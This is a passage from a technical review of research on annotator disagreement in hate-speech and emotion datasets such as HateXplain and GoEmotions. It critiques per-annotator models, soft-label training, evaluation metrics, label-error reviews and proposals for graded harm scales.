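The same three researchers built models that keep the annotators apart. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared three designs, all of which use BERT to turn a post into a list of 768 numbers:

- The ensemble has a complete BERT classifier for each annotator. A's and B's classifiers learn that the example post is hateful, C's learns that it is offensive, and the other annotators' classifiers never see it.
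- The multi-label model has one BERT for everyone, followed by a single layer with one yes-or-no output per annotator.
- The multi-task model also has one BERT for everyone, but each annotator has a separate output layer, or per-annotator head.

With three classes, the multi-task model's loss for the example post would be

L = −log q_A(hateful) − log q_B(hateful) − log q_C(offensive)

The heads for annotators who didn't label the post add nothing to the loss, but they still benefit from what the shared BERT learns. For a new post, every head predicts a label, and the most common one becomes the model's label. If 11 of 18 heads predict hateful and seven predict offensive, the label is hateful, and the split of 0.61 to 0.39 can serve as a predicted soft label.

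The team first used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts. About three of the 18 annotators voted on whether each post was hate speech. The baseline was an ordinary BERT classifier trained on majority labels.

| Model | Precision (majority label) | Recall (majority label) | F1 (majority label) | F1 (individual votes) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.573 | – | 21 minutes |
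| Ensemble | 0.640 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 158 minutes |
| Multi-label | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 0.607 | 23 minutes |
| Multi-task | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.632 | 22 minutes |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than the baseline, which was trained only on majority labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues think majority labels add noise because similar posts go to different annotators. One post may be labeled hateful and a similar one not, even if every annotator is consistent.

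Another explanation is that the baseline labeled too many posts hateful. It flagged about 40% more posts than the annotators' majority did, while the multi-task model flagged about as many as the majority did. The two models gave different labels to 1,945 posts, and for 80% of these the "hateful" label came from the baseline. A stricter threshold for the baseline might therefore have closed part of the gap.

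The multi-task model's advantage over the multi-label model is also hard to attribute to its design. For a yes-or-no question, a head with two outputs can express the same predictions as a head with one, so the advantage probably comes from training details.

For GoEmotions, the team tested only the multi-task model, on Ekman's six emotions. They used the individual votes on the comments in the smaller version of the data. The multi-task model scored higher than the baseline on joy and sadness and lower on the other four. Its average F1 was 0.452, against 0.460 for the baseline.

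The team attributed this result to annotators with few votes, so they repeated the test with the 53 people who had cast more than 1,000. The multi-task model now scored higher than the baseline on four emotions, and the team concluded that it does significantly better when each head has enough examples. The averages don't support this conclusion, because the multi-task model's F1 stayed at about 0.45 while the baseline's fell to the same level.

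### Uncertainty and disagreement

Separate heads also provide a measure of the model's uncertainty. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the variance of the heads' yes-or-no answers:

u = n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)²

where n₁ heads say yes and n₀ say no. If all the heads agree, u is 0, and if they split evenly, it is 0.25. The same formula measures disagreement among the human annotators, for whom a two-to-one vote gives 2 × 1 / 9, or 0.22.

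On the Gab posts, the heads' uncertainty followed human disagreement more closely than two standard measures did. One is the probability an ordinary classifier assigns to its answer. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer changes. The heads' uncertainty also followed disagreement more closely for the six GoEmotions emotions, except for joy when the researchers included all 82 annotators.

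The correlation was still only about 0.47 for the multi-task model on the Gab posts. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because three votes give only a rough measure of disagreement. More importantly, a single model the team trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so researchers who only want to know which posts are contentious don't need a head for each annotator.

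This uncertainty averaged 0.170 when the multi-task model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when the model got it right, so a platform moderating content could send the uncertain cases to a person. This would still miss some errors, since the heads sometimes predicted the same wrong label.

### Telling the model who is voting

The third method trains one classifier that takes both the text and the annotator's identity as input. The example post appears three times in the training data, labeled hateful for A and B and offensive for C. The loss for each copy is −log q(vote | post, annotator). Averaging the predictions for all annotators produces a soft label for a new post.

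The identity takes the form of an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add it to the vector that BERT uses for classification:

e′ = e + αa, with α = (Wₛs) · (Wₐa)

Here e is the original vector, a is the annotator's embedding and s is the average of the text's word vectors. Wₛ and Wₐ are tables of learned numbers. The weight α depends on both the text and the annotator, so C's embedding can affect a post with a slur more than a post about football.

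Deng and colleagues also tried an "annotation embedding". Each label has its own embedding, and an annotator's annotation embedding is the average of the embeddings of the labels they chose for other texts. If C labeled 60 of 100 other posts offensive and 40 normal, C's annotation embedding is 0.6 times the embedding for offensive plus 0.4 times the one for normal.

For GoEmotions, they merged the labels into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Even then, the votes on more than half of the comments covered at least two of the four groups. The table shows how often BERT predicted an individual vote correctly:

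| Input | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Text and the annotator's ID number, written as text | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Text and annotation embedding | 68.5% | 61.3% |
| Text and annotator embedding | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The annotator embedding raised accuracy by seven points for people the model had already seen. The annotation embedding, which records only how often each person uses each label, raised it by 5.5 points. Much of the seven-point gain may therefore come from habits, such as choosing Neutral often, rather than from different readings of particular comments. Deng and colleagues, however, think the annotator embedding captures individual differences in how people perceive emotion.

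Deng and colleagues divided the votes, not the comments, between training and test data, which makes these scores hard to compare with others. If they split the votes at random, more than nine in ten test comments also appeared in the training data with another annotator's vote. This overlap helped the text-only model too, so it doesn't explain the gain from embeddings, but accuracy on new comments would probably be lower.

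The embeddings didn't help with new annotators, because a model can't learn the habits of someone whose votes weren't in its training data. This limits the method for a platform that wants to predict how its users would react.

Other researchers have represented annotators in different ways. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) describes a model that adds an artificial word for the annotator to the end of each comment, and applies it to six of the GoEmotions emotions. In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues borrow a technique from recommendation systems to treat annotators like customers with different tastes in topics. In *Disagreement Matters* (2023), Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues combine a model's predictions for all annotators to estimate the labels a whole population would give.

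How well it works to model annotators separately depends partly on whether the data shows who cast each vote. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compared soft labels with an ensemble of separate models on two datasets, using cross-entropy, where lower is better. In a dataset of hateful tweets, 20 people had taken turns to label, but the data didn't show who cast which vote. Soft labels did better there, scoring 0.76 against the ensemble's 0.97. In a smaller dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, the researchers could identify all eight annotators, and the ensemble did better, scoring 0.68 against 0.98. The size of these gaps is uncertain because each model in the ensemble predicts a single label. If no model predicts a class that a human chose, the cross-entropy is infinite, so the scores depend on how the researchers handled such cases.

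### Scoring a model against the vote shares

Researchers who train on all the votes usually want to predict the vote shares, but accuracy against the majority label doesn't measure how well a model does this. Plank argues that evaluation should include more than that accuracy score, and Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues propose versions of the standard scores that use vote shares in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025). They build on work on audio by Harju and Mesaros, who warned in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) that converting vote shares to yes or no can make predictions look worse than they are.

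Soft accuracy is the overlap between the vote shares and the model's probabilities:

soft accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ)

N is the number of posts, Pᵢₖ is the share of annotators who chose class k for post i, and Qᵢₖ is the model's probability for that class. If the annotators of each post all agree and the model always gives one class a probability of 1, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

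Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The example post, with vote shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, shows how these scores differ from accuracy:

| Model's probabilities (hateful, offensive, normal) | Correct by majority label? | Soft accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
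|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0 | No | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Accuracy gives no credit for getting the shares exactly right, since a model that ignores C's vote scores just as well. It also counts the last prediction as wrong, although that prediction is closer to the votes than complete certainty is. Even a model that predicts the true shares will sometimes be counted as wrong, because three random votes can produce an unrepresentative majority.

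The usual test of a model's confidence, expected calibration error, penalizes training on soft labels even more. It checks whether answers to which a model gives a probability of, say, 0.62 are right 62% of the time. In Kohli's example, people split 62/25/13 on an item. A model that reproduces this split looks underconfident, because its top answer always matches the majority label but gets a probability of only 0.62. In his experiment, the calibration error was 0.036 after training on majority labels and 0.098 after training on soft labels. When he measured calibration against the vote shares instead, the error was 0.090 with majority labels and 0.031 with soft labels.

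Soft macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, as ordinary macro-F1 does:

soft macro-F1 = (1/K) Σₖ [ 2 Σᵢ min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ) / Σᵢ (Pᵢₖ + Qᵢₖ) ]

where K is the number of classes. Suppose a model gives the example post 0.9 hateful and 0.1 offensive, and gives a second post, which all three annotators called normal, 0.2 offensive and 0.8 normal. The overlaps are 0.77 and 0.80, so soft accuracy is 0.78. For hateful, soft F1 is 2 × 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.90), or 0.85. For normal it is 0.89, but for offensive it is only 2 × 0.10 / (0.33 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 0.32. The average, 0.69, shows more clearly than soft accuracy that the model handles one class badly.

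Kurniawan and colleagues subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1 to get a score, and prove that soft accuracy never exceeds it. When annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, soft accuracy is 0.70 but the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect.

The problem is worse when annotators can choose several labels from a long list. The Jensen–Shannon score then treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, and for most labels the answer is no and easy to predict. On a dataset with 33 possible labels, a model trained on majority labels had a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.985 but a soft micro-F1 of 0.645. GoEmotions has 28 labels, most of them rare, so its Jensen–Shannon scores would probably overstate a model's performance just as much.

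### Which methods and scores did best

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, which don't include GoEmotions or HateXplain. The datasets cover hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, moral sentiment, inference between sentences and legal problems. The researchers used small BERT-type models and the eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.

The two simplest methods, training on soft labels and listing each post once per vote, performed best. Each beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. They also generally did better than models with a separate part for each annotator or models trained directly to maximize soft accuracy or soft F1. Repeating each post did slightly better with LLaMA on some datasets, but it slows training, especially when each item has 100 votes.

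The results for moral sentiment are probably the best guide to GoEmotions, because the moral sentiment dataset also consists of Reddit comments, allows several labels and has between three and four votes per comment. On that dataset, the two simple methods, soft labels and repeated posts, beat majority labels on every score, but more complex methods often did better still. Seven of the eight combinations in which neither simple method was among the best came from the moral sentiment dataset.

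To find out which scores deserve trust, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 lawyers to compare the predictions of different methods on the legal dataset. They then checked which scores ranked the methods as the lawyers did:

| Score | Correlation with lawyers' judgments, RoBERTa | Correlation with lawyers' judgments, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary micro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft micro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
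| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

They recommend reporting both soft micro-F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score, with more emphasis on soft F1 because it is easier to interpret. The evidence for this is weak. With RoBERTa, soft F1 was not meaningfully better than ordinary F1, and with LLaMA none of the correlations was statistically significant. The legal dataset is also private, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

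Entropy correlation measures whether a model is most uncertain where people disagree most. The case against it depends on what it is used for. The lawyers judged which predictions were more accurate, not which model better predicted where people would disagree. Kohli's use of it still makes sense if the goal is to find contentious posts.

### Too few votes and too few posts

All these methods need more votes than the three to five per item that GoEmotions and HateXplain provide. Kohli trained models on between three and 100 votes per item. Ten votes were enough for about 90% of the possible improvement in predicting vote shares, but ranking items by how much people disagreed took 20 to 50. He expects these numbers to differ for other tasks.

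A shortage of votes does limited harm in training, because errors in individual soft labels partly cancel out over thousands of similar posts. That may be why soft labels worked on the moral sentiment data. The shortage is a bigger problem in testing. If 70% of all annotators would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive, a model that predicts exactly these shares will have an average soft accuracy of only 0.79 when scored against the votes of three randomly chosen annotators.

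Soft accuracy can even give a worse model a higher score. If the true shares of two labels are 85% and 15%, a model that predicts those shares scores 0.82 on average, but a model that assigns 100% to the more common label scores 0.85. This happens because three annotators will usually all choose that label, which gives the second model a full score. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because predicting the true shares always gives the best average score. Researchers should therefore report cross-entropy alongside soft accuracy for datasets with three votes per post.

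When a model has a separate head for each annotator, some heads have few votes to train on. In the GoEmotions training data, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 votes, and six had fewer than 100. Annotators chose fear in only 1.6% of votes on average, so a head with 1,000 votes has about 16 examples of fear. Some heads had no examples of at least one emotion. Training separate heads on HateXplain would be harder still, because it has only about 239 votes per annotator.

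Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one head, an idea that *Beyond Majority Voting* takes up. They also suggest keeping only the heads that perform best, as Xu and colleagues did with their ensembles. But a head may score badly because its annotator often disagrees with the others, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that selecting heads to match the majority could exclude minority views again. They also warn that modelling an annotator's biases could threaten their anonymity, particularly when there are few annotators.

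### Back to a majority

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give their model a separate head for each annotator, but use the majority vote among the heads as the final label. If five of 18 annotators consistently regard a certain kind of joke as hateful, their heads may learn to predict this perfectly, yet the majority label will still be "not hateful" every time. Averaging the heads' predictions would give 0.28, which reflects the five votes but doesn't show that they come from the same people each time.

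The majority label on a Gab post also comes from only about three people, whereas the model's majority vote counts all 18 heads. This could make the model's answer more representative of the annotator pool, but the test still scores it against the original voters' majority label. On GoEmotions, the head for an annotator who labelled a handful of comments counts as much as the head for one who labelled thousands. All 82 heads represent English speakers from India, so no way of combining them can add the views of Americans or anyone else outside the pool.

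The separate answers are still useful if researchers keep them. A platform could ask a moderator to look at any post that a quarter of the heads label hateful, or give more weight to annotators from the group under attack if it knew which ones belonged to it. The organizers of a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement have adapted their scoring to such uses. They dropped scores based on majority labels and set two tasks, predicting the vote shares and predicting each annotator's choice (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

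## The line between hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain

In a 2026 paper, Muhumuza and colleagues tried two of these methods, soft labels and per-annotator heads, on HateXplain. They argue that the dataset's annotators disagree mainly about whether a post is offensive or hateful, and that majority voting discards the views of whoever is outvoted. They counted the split votes in the test set, then compared three classifiers to see whether keeping the individual votes helped.

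### Where the votes split

Every split post in the benchmark has two votes for one class and one for another.

| Majority label | Test posts | Split posts | Share split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 594 | 300 | 50.5% |
| Offensive | 548 | 372 | 67.9% |
| Normal | 782 | 278 | 35.5% |
| Total | 1,924 | 950 | 49.4% |

On 405 of the 950 split posts (42.6%), annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues call these boundary cases and conclude that disagreement concentrates at the line between the two labels.

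The split posts are moderately concentrated between hateful and offensive. An even spread across the three pairs of classes would put a third of the split posts, about 317, on each pair. If annotators voted at random, with 40% of votes for normal and 30% for each of the other classes (roughly the actual shares), only 24% of split posts would be between hateful and offensive.

The line between hateful and offensive posts, which the paper singles out, may still not be the most disputed one. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 545 splits were between offensive and normal and how many were between hateful and normal. If fewer than 140 were between hateful and normal, then more splits were between offensive and normal than between hateful and offensive.

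Muhumuza and colleagues also cite a chi-square test (χ² = 135.2, p < 0.0001), but it only compares the three rates in the table's last column. The result would be the same if every outvoted annotator on an offensive post had chosen normal. The published χ² follows from the class totals in the table, which Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) also report in *To Jev or Not?*, so the test size of 1,892 that Muhumuza and colleagues state seems to be a mistake.

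Annotators would probably disagree most often on offensive posts even if the lines separating offensive from hateful and from normal were equally clear, because offensive is the middle class. Suppose each annotator has a 15% chance of choosing a label one class too severe and a 15% chance of choosing one class too mild, where such a class exists. Three annotators would then not all agree on 39% of hateful or normal posts (1 − 0.85³) and 66% of offensive ones (1 − 0.70³). The actual rates are 42% for hateful and normal posts together and 68% for offensive posts.

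This simple model doesn't explain why annotators split more often on hateful posts than on normal ones. A blurred line between hateful and offensive posts would, so the paper's main idea remains plausible.

### Three classifiers

Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. For a new post, the third model averages the probabilities from all its heads. The table gives each model's accuracy against the majority label, and its average confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) on the boundary cases it got wrong.

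| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Split posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Boundary cases | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Split posts with a hateful majority | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Split posts with an offensive majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Confidence when wrong on a boundary case | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

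All three models did much worse on split posts, and soft labels made no significant difference. The model with per-annotator heads dropped the most, by 28 points, and correctly classified only a quarter of the split posts that most annotators had labeled offensive.

But the published figures imply that this model labelled about 71% of split normal posts correctly, against 57% for the model trained on majority labels. It seems to avoid the middle class, offensive. Averaging may be one reason. If strict annotators' heads favour hateful and lenient annotators' heads favour normal, offensive may never get the highest average score. Each head also had few votes to learn from. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views.

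A larger problem is that the paper scores models against the majority label, which it argues is unreliable on posts where annotators disagreed. Cross-entropy against the annotators' votes would have been a better test of the soft labels and the heads.

Muscato and colleagues scored BERT models on HateXplain against the annotators' vote shares, with mixed results. Soft labels and soft rationales together cut the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.180 to 0.118 for one training method, but for another, a soft version raised it from the original's 0.125 to 0.139.

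Muhumuza and colleagues also say that about 70% of predictions on split posts matched the majority label, but the share is 55% to 58% according to their accuracy figures. For the model trained on majority labels, 58% of predictions matched the majority and 29% matched the outvoted annotator, so at least one annotator agreed with the model on 87% of split posts. In the remaining 13%, the model predicted the class that no annotator chose. The 70% seems to include these predictions.

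The confidence figures are the most useful result for a platform that sends uncertain posts to a moderator, but they cover only errors. A model that gave every answer a probability of about 0.5 would also have low confidence when wrong, and its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes. Averaging 106 heads that disagree lowers confidence on right answers too. To show that low confidence indicates a likely error, the paper would also need to report confidence on the boundary cases the heads got right.

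### How much of the drop is built in

Some drop on split posts is unavoidable. A vote chosen at random from a post's three annotators will always match the majority label on posts where all three agreed, but only two-thirds of the time on split posts. This 33-point drop is larger than any model's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the annotator's own vote helped to decide the label. A fourth annotator from the same pool would be a better comparison. HateXplain has no fourth votes, but the Dirichlet-multinomial, a standard statistical model in which each post has its own mix of likely answers, can estimate them. If nₖ of a post's three votes are for class k, the probability that a fourth annotator also chooses k is

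P(k) = (nₖ + A·mₖ) / (3 + A), with A = 1/α − 1

Here mₖ is the class's share of all votes and α is Krippendorff's alpha. HateXplain's alpha of 0.46 gives A = 1.17. If all three annotators voted offensive, a fourth would do the same with a probability of (3 + 1.17 × 0.30) / 4.17, or 0.80. The probability would fall to 0.56 if only two of the three voted offensive. The model fits the data well. It predicts that annotators would be unanimous on 49% of posts and cast three different votes on 4%, and the actual figures are about 49% and 5%.

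| Who or what labels the post | Agreed posts | Split posts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the post's own annotators | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| A fourth annotator (estimated) | 82% | 57% | 25 |
| BERT, majority labels | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| BERT, soft labels | 80% | 58% | 23 |
| BERT, per-annotator heads | 83% | 55% | 28 |

Two of the three models probably lose no more accuracy on split posts than another annotator would. Muhumuza and colleagues are right that overall accuracy hides the difference between agreed and split posts, but that difference is poor evidence that training on majority labels damaged the model. It also gives little support to their conclusion that only better annotation can help, since no training method could remove a drop that comes from how the labels were made.

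### Same words, different labels

Split votes could come from annotators who misread posts. To test this, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels, expecting less overlap if one of them had misread the post. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number highlighted by at least one of them.

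For example, Muscato and colleagues reproduce a post that insults people who support illegal immigration and Muslim refugees. Two annotators called it hateful and one called it offensive. One of the first two highlighted six words, and the one who called it offensive highlighted eight. They had five words in common out of nine highlighted between them, so the similarity of their highlights is 5/9, or 0.56.

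Among pairs of annotators who labelled a boundary case differently, 58.2% had a similarity of at least 0.5 between the words they highlighted, and many had highlighted exactly the same words. The average similarity was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the annotators considered the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate.

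The way HateXplain's team collected the highlights undermines this inference. The team asked for them in a second step, only on posts that the majority had labelled hateful or offensive, and wanted words that could justify the final label. An annotator who had voted "offensive" may therefore have been highlighting words to justify the label "hateful". The team also couldn't always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some highlights come from people who hadn't cast the original vote.

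Even with each annotator's own highlights, the test could rule out only some errors. An annotator who noticed the right words but clicked the wrong button, or misunderstood the definition of hate, would highlight the same words as everyone else. Almost any reader would highlight an obvious slur.

Annotators can also have considered disagreements about a post's target, which changing the threshold for hate would not settle. The dissenter on the post about immigration also highlighted an insult to the supporters' intelligence, which the other two did not. Perhaps this person thought that the post attacked political opponents rather than refugees.

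The paper describes the pattern only as "consistent with" different thresholds and notes that three votes per post can't distinguish such differences from noise. Muhumuza and colleagues go further in the abstract they published for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, stating that annotators differ "not because one is wrong" but because they hold different values.

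Annotators' thresholds certainly differ elsewhere. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that, in another dataset, teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people tended to see more. Researchers could use HateXplain's annotator ID numbers to check whether people who chose "hateful" more often than others on half of their posts also did so on the other half. If they did, different thresholds would be a much better explanation than carelessness.

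### Two reviews of the labels

Other researchers put more of the blame on bad labels. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT model that disagreed with the annotators' majority label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection independently reviewed these apparent errors and judged 335 of them (56.1%) to be labelling problems. They found posts labelled normal that demeaned people for their identity, posts labelled hateful that had no clear target, and similar posts of which some were labelled hateful and others offensive. Removing the 335 posts from the test set raised the model's accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814.

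Removing any 335 of the 597 errors would have raised that run's accuracy from 69% to 83%, whether or not the labels were wrong. The reviewers didn't look at the 1,325 posts where the model's prediction matched the majority label. Some of those labels may be just as bad, because a model trained on flawed labels learns to repeat them. If the reviewers had objected to 56% of these posts too, removing every post they objected to would have left accuracy at 69%.

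The reviewers also knew that a model had disagreed with every label they saw, which may have made them more suspicious of the labels. A fairer review would mix in posts where the model agreed with the label, and hide both the label and the prediction. Eilertsen and colleagues concede that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements.

The votes suggest that many are. The BERT model that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels made about 594 errors, almost as many as the model of Eilertsen and colleagues. About 400 were on posts that had split the annotators, and in 276 cases the model gave the same answer as the outvoted annotator. If the model of Eilertsen and colleagues behaved similarly, one of the three annotators had also given the model's answer in nearly half of its errors. A reviewer who prefers such an answer may only be adding another opinion to those of the three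 annotators.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose the posts for a second review without using a model. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, they started with the 350 tweets in the test set that had split votes, 76 of which were still accessible. Three of the researchers relabelled those 76 using the United Nations' definition of hate speech and other tweets by the same people. They judged 37 of the original labels (48.7%) to be wrong.

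The 48.7% figure is also hard to interpret. A label that is wrong under the United Nations' definition can be right under the one HateXplain's annotators had. The researchers' own votes had an alpha of only 0.52 before they discussed their differences, so another team might well have changed different labels. Most importantly, a fourth annotator would probably reject the majority label on about 43% of split posts, and with only 76 tweets, 48.7% is not clearly different from 43%.

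*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a better way to separate errors from real differences. Its annotators labeled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense, without being told to agree on one answer. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepts the reason for it, and more than one label can be valid for the same pair. HateXplain's highlights can't replace such explanations, so applying this method to its posts would require new annotation.

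### Accuracy since 2020

The best BERT classifier in the original paper had an accuracy of 0.698, and accuracy with BERT has barely changed in six years of further work. Several models in the table also learned from the annotators' rationales.

| Year | Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BERT (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.690 | 0.674 |
| 2020 | BERT with rationales (Mathew and colleagues) | 0.698 | 0.687 |
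| 2022 | BERT with rationales (Kim, Lee and Sohn) | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| 2025 | BERT with rationales (Eilertsen and colleagues) | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| 2026 | Three BERT models (Muhumuza and colleagues) | 0.688–0.691 | – |
| 2026 | New BERT versions with rationales (Muscato and colleagues) | 0.659–0.704 | 0.659–0.687 |

The simplest explanation is that these models are all versions of the same 2018 language model. Most of the researchers were also trying to improve its explanations or handling of disagreement, and were content if accuracy didn't fall. So the table shows little about what a stronger model could do.

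Larger models have not done much better, though. *HateCOT* (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama on 12,088 HateXplain posts. The model has 13 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as BERT, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.72. Paschalides and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the definitions from Davidson and colleagues but did not train it on HateXplain, and it scored 0.604. A simple classifier based on words and short strings of letters scored 0.639 after training on 5,000 HateXplain posts.

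GPT-6 Sol surely interprets the posts better than a program that counts words, but it had no information about where these annotators drew their lines. It labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful and only 14% normal, so when it disagreed with the annotators about an offensive post, it was usually stricter than they were. Paschalides and colleagues had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the score, but reasoning could not have revealed the annotators' unpublished instructions.

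Scores are much higher without the offensive class. In *DMDIntel* (2026), three language models with three to seven billion parameters scored 82% to 84% when the only labels were hateful and normal. This fits the idea that the offensive class causes much of the difficulty, though choosing between two labels is also easier than choosing among three.

Disagreement between annotators probably explains most of the rest. By the estimate above, a fourth annotator would match about 70% of the majority labels in the test set, almost exactly as many as BERT. A classifier can do better than one person because it can learn the average view of many annotators. Under the same statistical model, a classifier that always gave the most common answer in the whole annotator pool would match roughly 80% of the labels. In the other 20%, the majority among the three annotators would differ by chance from the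 pool's most common answer. But for many posts, the text may not be enough to predict that answer.

Bad labels must also play some part, but neither review gives a usable estimate of how many there are. Relabelling a random sample of test posts with ten or more new annotators would help separate the explanations. If the new majority often contradicted unanimous old labels, the problem would be the old labels, whereas if the new annotators split on the same posts as before, the problem would be the posts themselves.

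### Would a graded scale help?

Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They also recommend having people review uncertain cases and recruiting annotators from the groups the posts target, with fair pay, warnings and mental-health support. They predict that a graded scale would reduce disagreement between annotators over borderline posts and lessen the models' drop in performance on posts that annotators disagreed on.

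A scale would record more detail. With the current classes, two annotators who see almost the same degree of harm may have to choose different labels, whereas on a scale they might choose 3 and 4. Researchers could also correct for strictness. If one annotator's ratings average half a point above those of others who rated the same posts, researchers could subtract half a point from each of that annotator's ratings.

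It would also let each platform choose its own cut-off. Paschalides and colleagues tested something similar with three models that scored posts for hatefulness. They replaced the cut-off of 0.5 with the one that worked best for each model on 200 labelled posts. Macro-F1 for separating hateful posts from all others rose from 0.733 to 0.795 for one model, from 0.688 to 0.737 for another and from 0.738 to 0.756 for the third. So some of the mismatch between the models' output and the annotators' labels came only from where the cut-off was set. People, however, may not use a scale as consistently as models do.

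The prediction that a scale would reduce disagreement is hard to test, because people will probably choose exactly the same option less often when they have five options instead of three. A weighted measure that treats 3 and 4 as nearly the same could show more agreement, but partly because it gives small differences less weight. A fair experiment would randomly assign annotators to use either the three classes or the scale on the same posts. Researchers could then convert the ratings into three classes, with cut-offs chosen on other posts, and compare the two groups' alphas.

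A more basic objection is that hateful and offensive posts differ in kind as well as degree. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as attacking people as members of a group. A vicious threat against a personal enemy may do more harm than a mild slur against a minority, but only the slur could count as hate speech. A single scale of harm would rank the threat higher and lose the distinction the classes were meant to capture.

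HateXplain's annotators may not have known exactly how to distinguish hateful posts from offensive ones. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) checked the published definitions of six hate speech datasets for nine features, such as whether stereotypes, slurs or incitement to violence count as hate. HateXplain's definition covered only two, both about which groups can be targets. The annotators' instructions may have been more detailed, but Mathew and colleagues haven't published them.

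Asking separately whether a post attacks a group and how severe it is would distinguish kind from degree. Paschalides and colleagues tried a version of this with models, asking whether a post targeted a group and, separately, whether it was abusive towards that group. This raised one small model's macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.733 to 0.775 but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 0.776 to 0.720. The result is weak evidence about whether people would agree more, because the original annotators answered a different question. But they also named the groups under attack, so a new study could keep those answers and ask only about severity.

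## Disagreement over which words justify a label

Annotators can agree that a post is hateful but choose different words to justify the label. HateXplain records this disagreement in its rationales, which are the words that annotators highlighted. Researchers have used these rationales to train classifiers to focus on the words people consider important, and to check whether a classifier's apparent reasons look convincing.

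### Collecting the highlights

Mathew and colleagues had two or three people, not always the original annotators, highlight the words that justified the label in each of the 11,415 posts whose majority label was hateful or offensive. These people marked about 5.5 words per post, while the average post in the dataset has 23 words. They marked almost the same number in offensive posts as in hateful ones.

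The HateXplain paper doesn't explain what happened when an annotator labeled a post "normal" but was outvoted. That annotator may have been left out of the highlighting, which would explain why some posts have only two sets of highlights. If so, the highlights exclude the people who disagreed most.

### Turning highlights into a training target

Suppose three people highlight words in the sentence "That referee is a useless clown". One marks only "clown", another marks "useless" and "clown", and the last marks "referee" as well. Mathew and colleagues' method calculates the share of people who marked each word, mᵢ, and passes these shares through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1:

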